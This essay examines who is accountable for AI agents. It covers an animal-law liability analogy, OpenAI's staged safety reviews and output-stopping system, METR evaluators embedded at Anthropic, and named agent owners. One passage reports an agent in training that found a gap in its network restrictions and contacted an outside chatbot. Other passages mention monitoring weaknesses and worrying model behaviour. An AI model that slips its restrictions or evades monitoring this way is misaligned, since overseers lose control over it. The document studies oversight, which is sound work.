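Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the legal system already has a framework for deciding who is accountable for what AI systems do. With Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, he proposes treating AI agents roughly as medieval English law treated animals. People then regarded most domesticated dogs as safe, regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and set out to eliminate wolves (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). The proposal sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether anyone can be held accountable for them.

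| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot, which told employers they could take a share of workers' tips | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that decides which emergency patients doctors see first | Wolf: agents that earn money, write software and create more agents |

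One way to think about liability is to compare AI agents to animals. If an agent is like a Pomeranian, its owner would correct its mistakes and compensate victims. If it is like a pit bull, its owner would also face closer regulation. If it is like a fox, its creator might be liable only for malice or extreme carelessness.

The scheme usefully separates danger from ownership, which people often confuse when an agent surprises them. Farrar describes the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI ran those agents and came forward within days, so by the proposal's two tests the agents look more like escaped pit bulls. MJ Rathbun was nearer to a fox until its operator came forward. An agent's category may therefore depend on whether its owner has registered it, and a person who wants to avoid liability has a reason to stay anonymous.

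The comparison with a dog is weakest where several companies control an agent, because a dog usually has one owner. Three companies control the rent agent, so if it is treated like a dog, the tenant knows that somebody should pay but not which company.

### Reviews and the power to halt

Companies can also hold their own staff accountable before any harm occurs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages, which are research in closed environments, use by staff and release to outsiders. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move between stages, according to a detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An internal advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

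OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes that no frontier training run using reinforcement learning should continue without structured safety documentation. A full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, remains an aspiration. Some internal rules respond to legal requirements. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to SB 53 and the AI Act, while its older Preparedness Framework also covers voluntary practices that go beyond the law, which the company can withdraw.

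Lerner and Tetlock's findings support reviews like these, because builders know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves. But the reviewers work for a company that wants to release its models, so builders can guess which answer would please their employer.

After a review, someone still has to be able to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. It works even if the researcher who wrote the job included no way to stop it, and it also halts output if the central system fails. It would have been less useful in June, when on-call staff decided to let a hacking test continue.

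On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that the job ran for about another two and a half hours. A 35-second stop switch would have shortened that delay only if staff had trouble stopping the job. If they were unsure whether the behaviour justified stopping it, they needed clearer criteria, and if they were waiting for permission, they needed more authority.

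OpenAI also says it investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they did any damage, which is accountability for process. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the advisory group settles disagreements. This lets a worried engineer raise a concern without relying on their own manager, but it doesn't protect the engineer's job. That protection may matter more to staff since the October dismissals.

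### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators do not depend on a company manager for promotion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it will show outsiders the evidence and let them publish reasoned conclusions.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) sets out the terms on which Anthropic gives internal access to six people from METR, an outside evaluator. They get company computers, offices and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, except for a few categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing. It can demand the removal of information in categories agreed in advance, and it has the final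 say on what falls into them, but METR may state publicly what access it actually had. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers see only what the company selects and need its approval to publish.

A METR review published five days after the announcement shows why access matters. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. METR concluded from unpublished examples of worrying behaviour that some risks were higher, and Anthropic's monitoring weaker, than the public report suggested. METR wrote the review under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto. Anthropic removed nothing, but this doesn't show how it would respond to a more damaging finding.

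Readers still have to take much of this on trust. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) complains that the public gets METR's verdicts without the evidence. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

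SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, it has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and its staff are too close to the people they evaluate. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges wrote in September, before the detailed terms, but the terms answer only part of the objection. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who have the backing of a regulator that can give the bank orders. METR can question Anthropic's staff and judge them in public, but the consequences depend on customers, journalists and governments.

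METR meets three of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, since it is well informed and interested in process, and Anthropic's invitation makes its questions legitimate. It may not meet another, because staff may find it fairly easy to guess what METR wants to hear, particularly if they know its people socially. Embedded evaluators could also carry out the independent study of staff that is missing for the Hugging Face incident.

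### A named owner or an appointed scapegoat

Many of these measures still involve groups. A simpler proposal is to name one person as the owner of each agent. The tenant would then know whom to contact, as would colleagues who noticed a fault. Naming an owner is also one way out of the volunteer's dilemma, because it settles who should act.

The objection to naming an owner is that a company could use that person as a moral crumple zone. A letting company might make its most junior operator the owner, keep the staffing budget with head office, and dismiss the operator after a wrongful eviction. Managers might even become less careful, because they would know in advance who would take the blame.

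Defenders of named owners can reply that an owner must have authority, information and liability together. Earlier cases show what happens when one is missing. The bank employees whom Lee and colleagues interviewed lacked authority, OpenAI's leaders lacked information on 5 July, and MJ Rathbun's operator had almost no chance of being held liable while anonymous.

A letting company can check whether the agent's owner has real authority over it. The owner should be able to see bank records as well as the ledger, receive complaints directly and stop all notices without asking anyone. The company could test this authority by having the owner halt the agent one morning without warning and seeing whether a manager overrules the decision. If the owner asks for more staff and a director refuses, a written record of the refusal would move responsibility for the shortage to the director.

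The owner's liability should also depend on conduct, as it has for senior managers under British banking rules since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Under a similar rule, an owner who had tested the payment matcher and reported its faults would not be liable even if a notice went wrong. The AI Act's requirement that supervisors have competence, training and authority also supports the reply, but the Act cannot guarantee that an employee will dare to use that authority.

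Even a well-equipped accountable employee at the letting company could not rewrite the payment matcher. The software maker and the model company would each need an accountable employee too, with a duty to pass on what they learn. Otherwise the letting company's employee would answer for other firms' mistakes. Victims should also keep their claim against the companies, because an employee can seldom pay for the harm. A company that could pass all its liability to an employee would also have less reason to prevent further harm.

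### Whether any of this changes what builders do

No study seems to have measured whether a liability law, a named owner or an embedded evaluator changes the conduct of people who build AI agents. Vance and colleagues measured what university employees said they would do, and *Do the Right Thing* tested advertising professionals in a simulation. OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident, but it was responding to the incident itself, bad publicity and political pressure, so nobody can separate their effects.

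The new laws will be hard to study too. Even if EU countries put the product liability rules into national law at different times, comparing those countries may show little, because a company that sells the same agent throughout Europe will probably prepare for the strictest country and change its conduct everywhere at once. The number of lawsuits is also a misleading measure, since a law that makes claims easier can increase it while products get safer.

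A large software maker could run the kind of field trial that the National Academies recommended. It could name owners for a randomly chosen half of its agents, give them the authority and information described above, and plant harmless faults in every agent's test version. If staff normally reported half the faults and naming owners raised that to 65%, the company would need about 170 planted faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if faults in the same agent tended to go unreported together. The company could test the scapegoat objection by adding a third group, whose owners got the title and the liability but no new powers.
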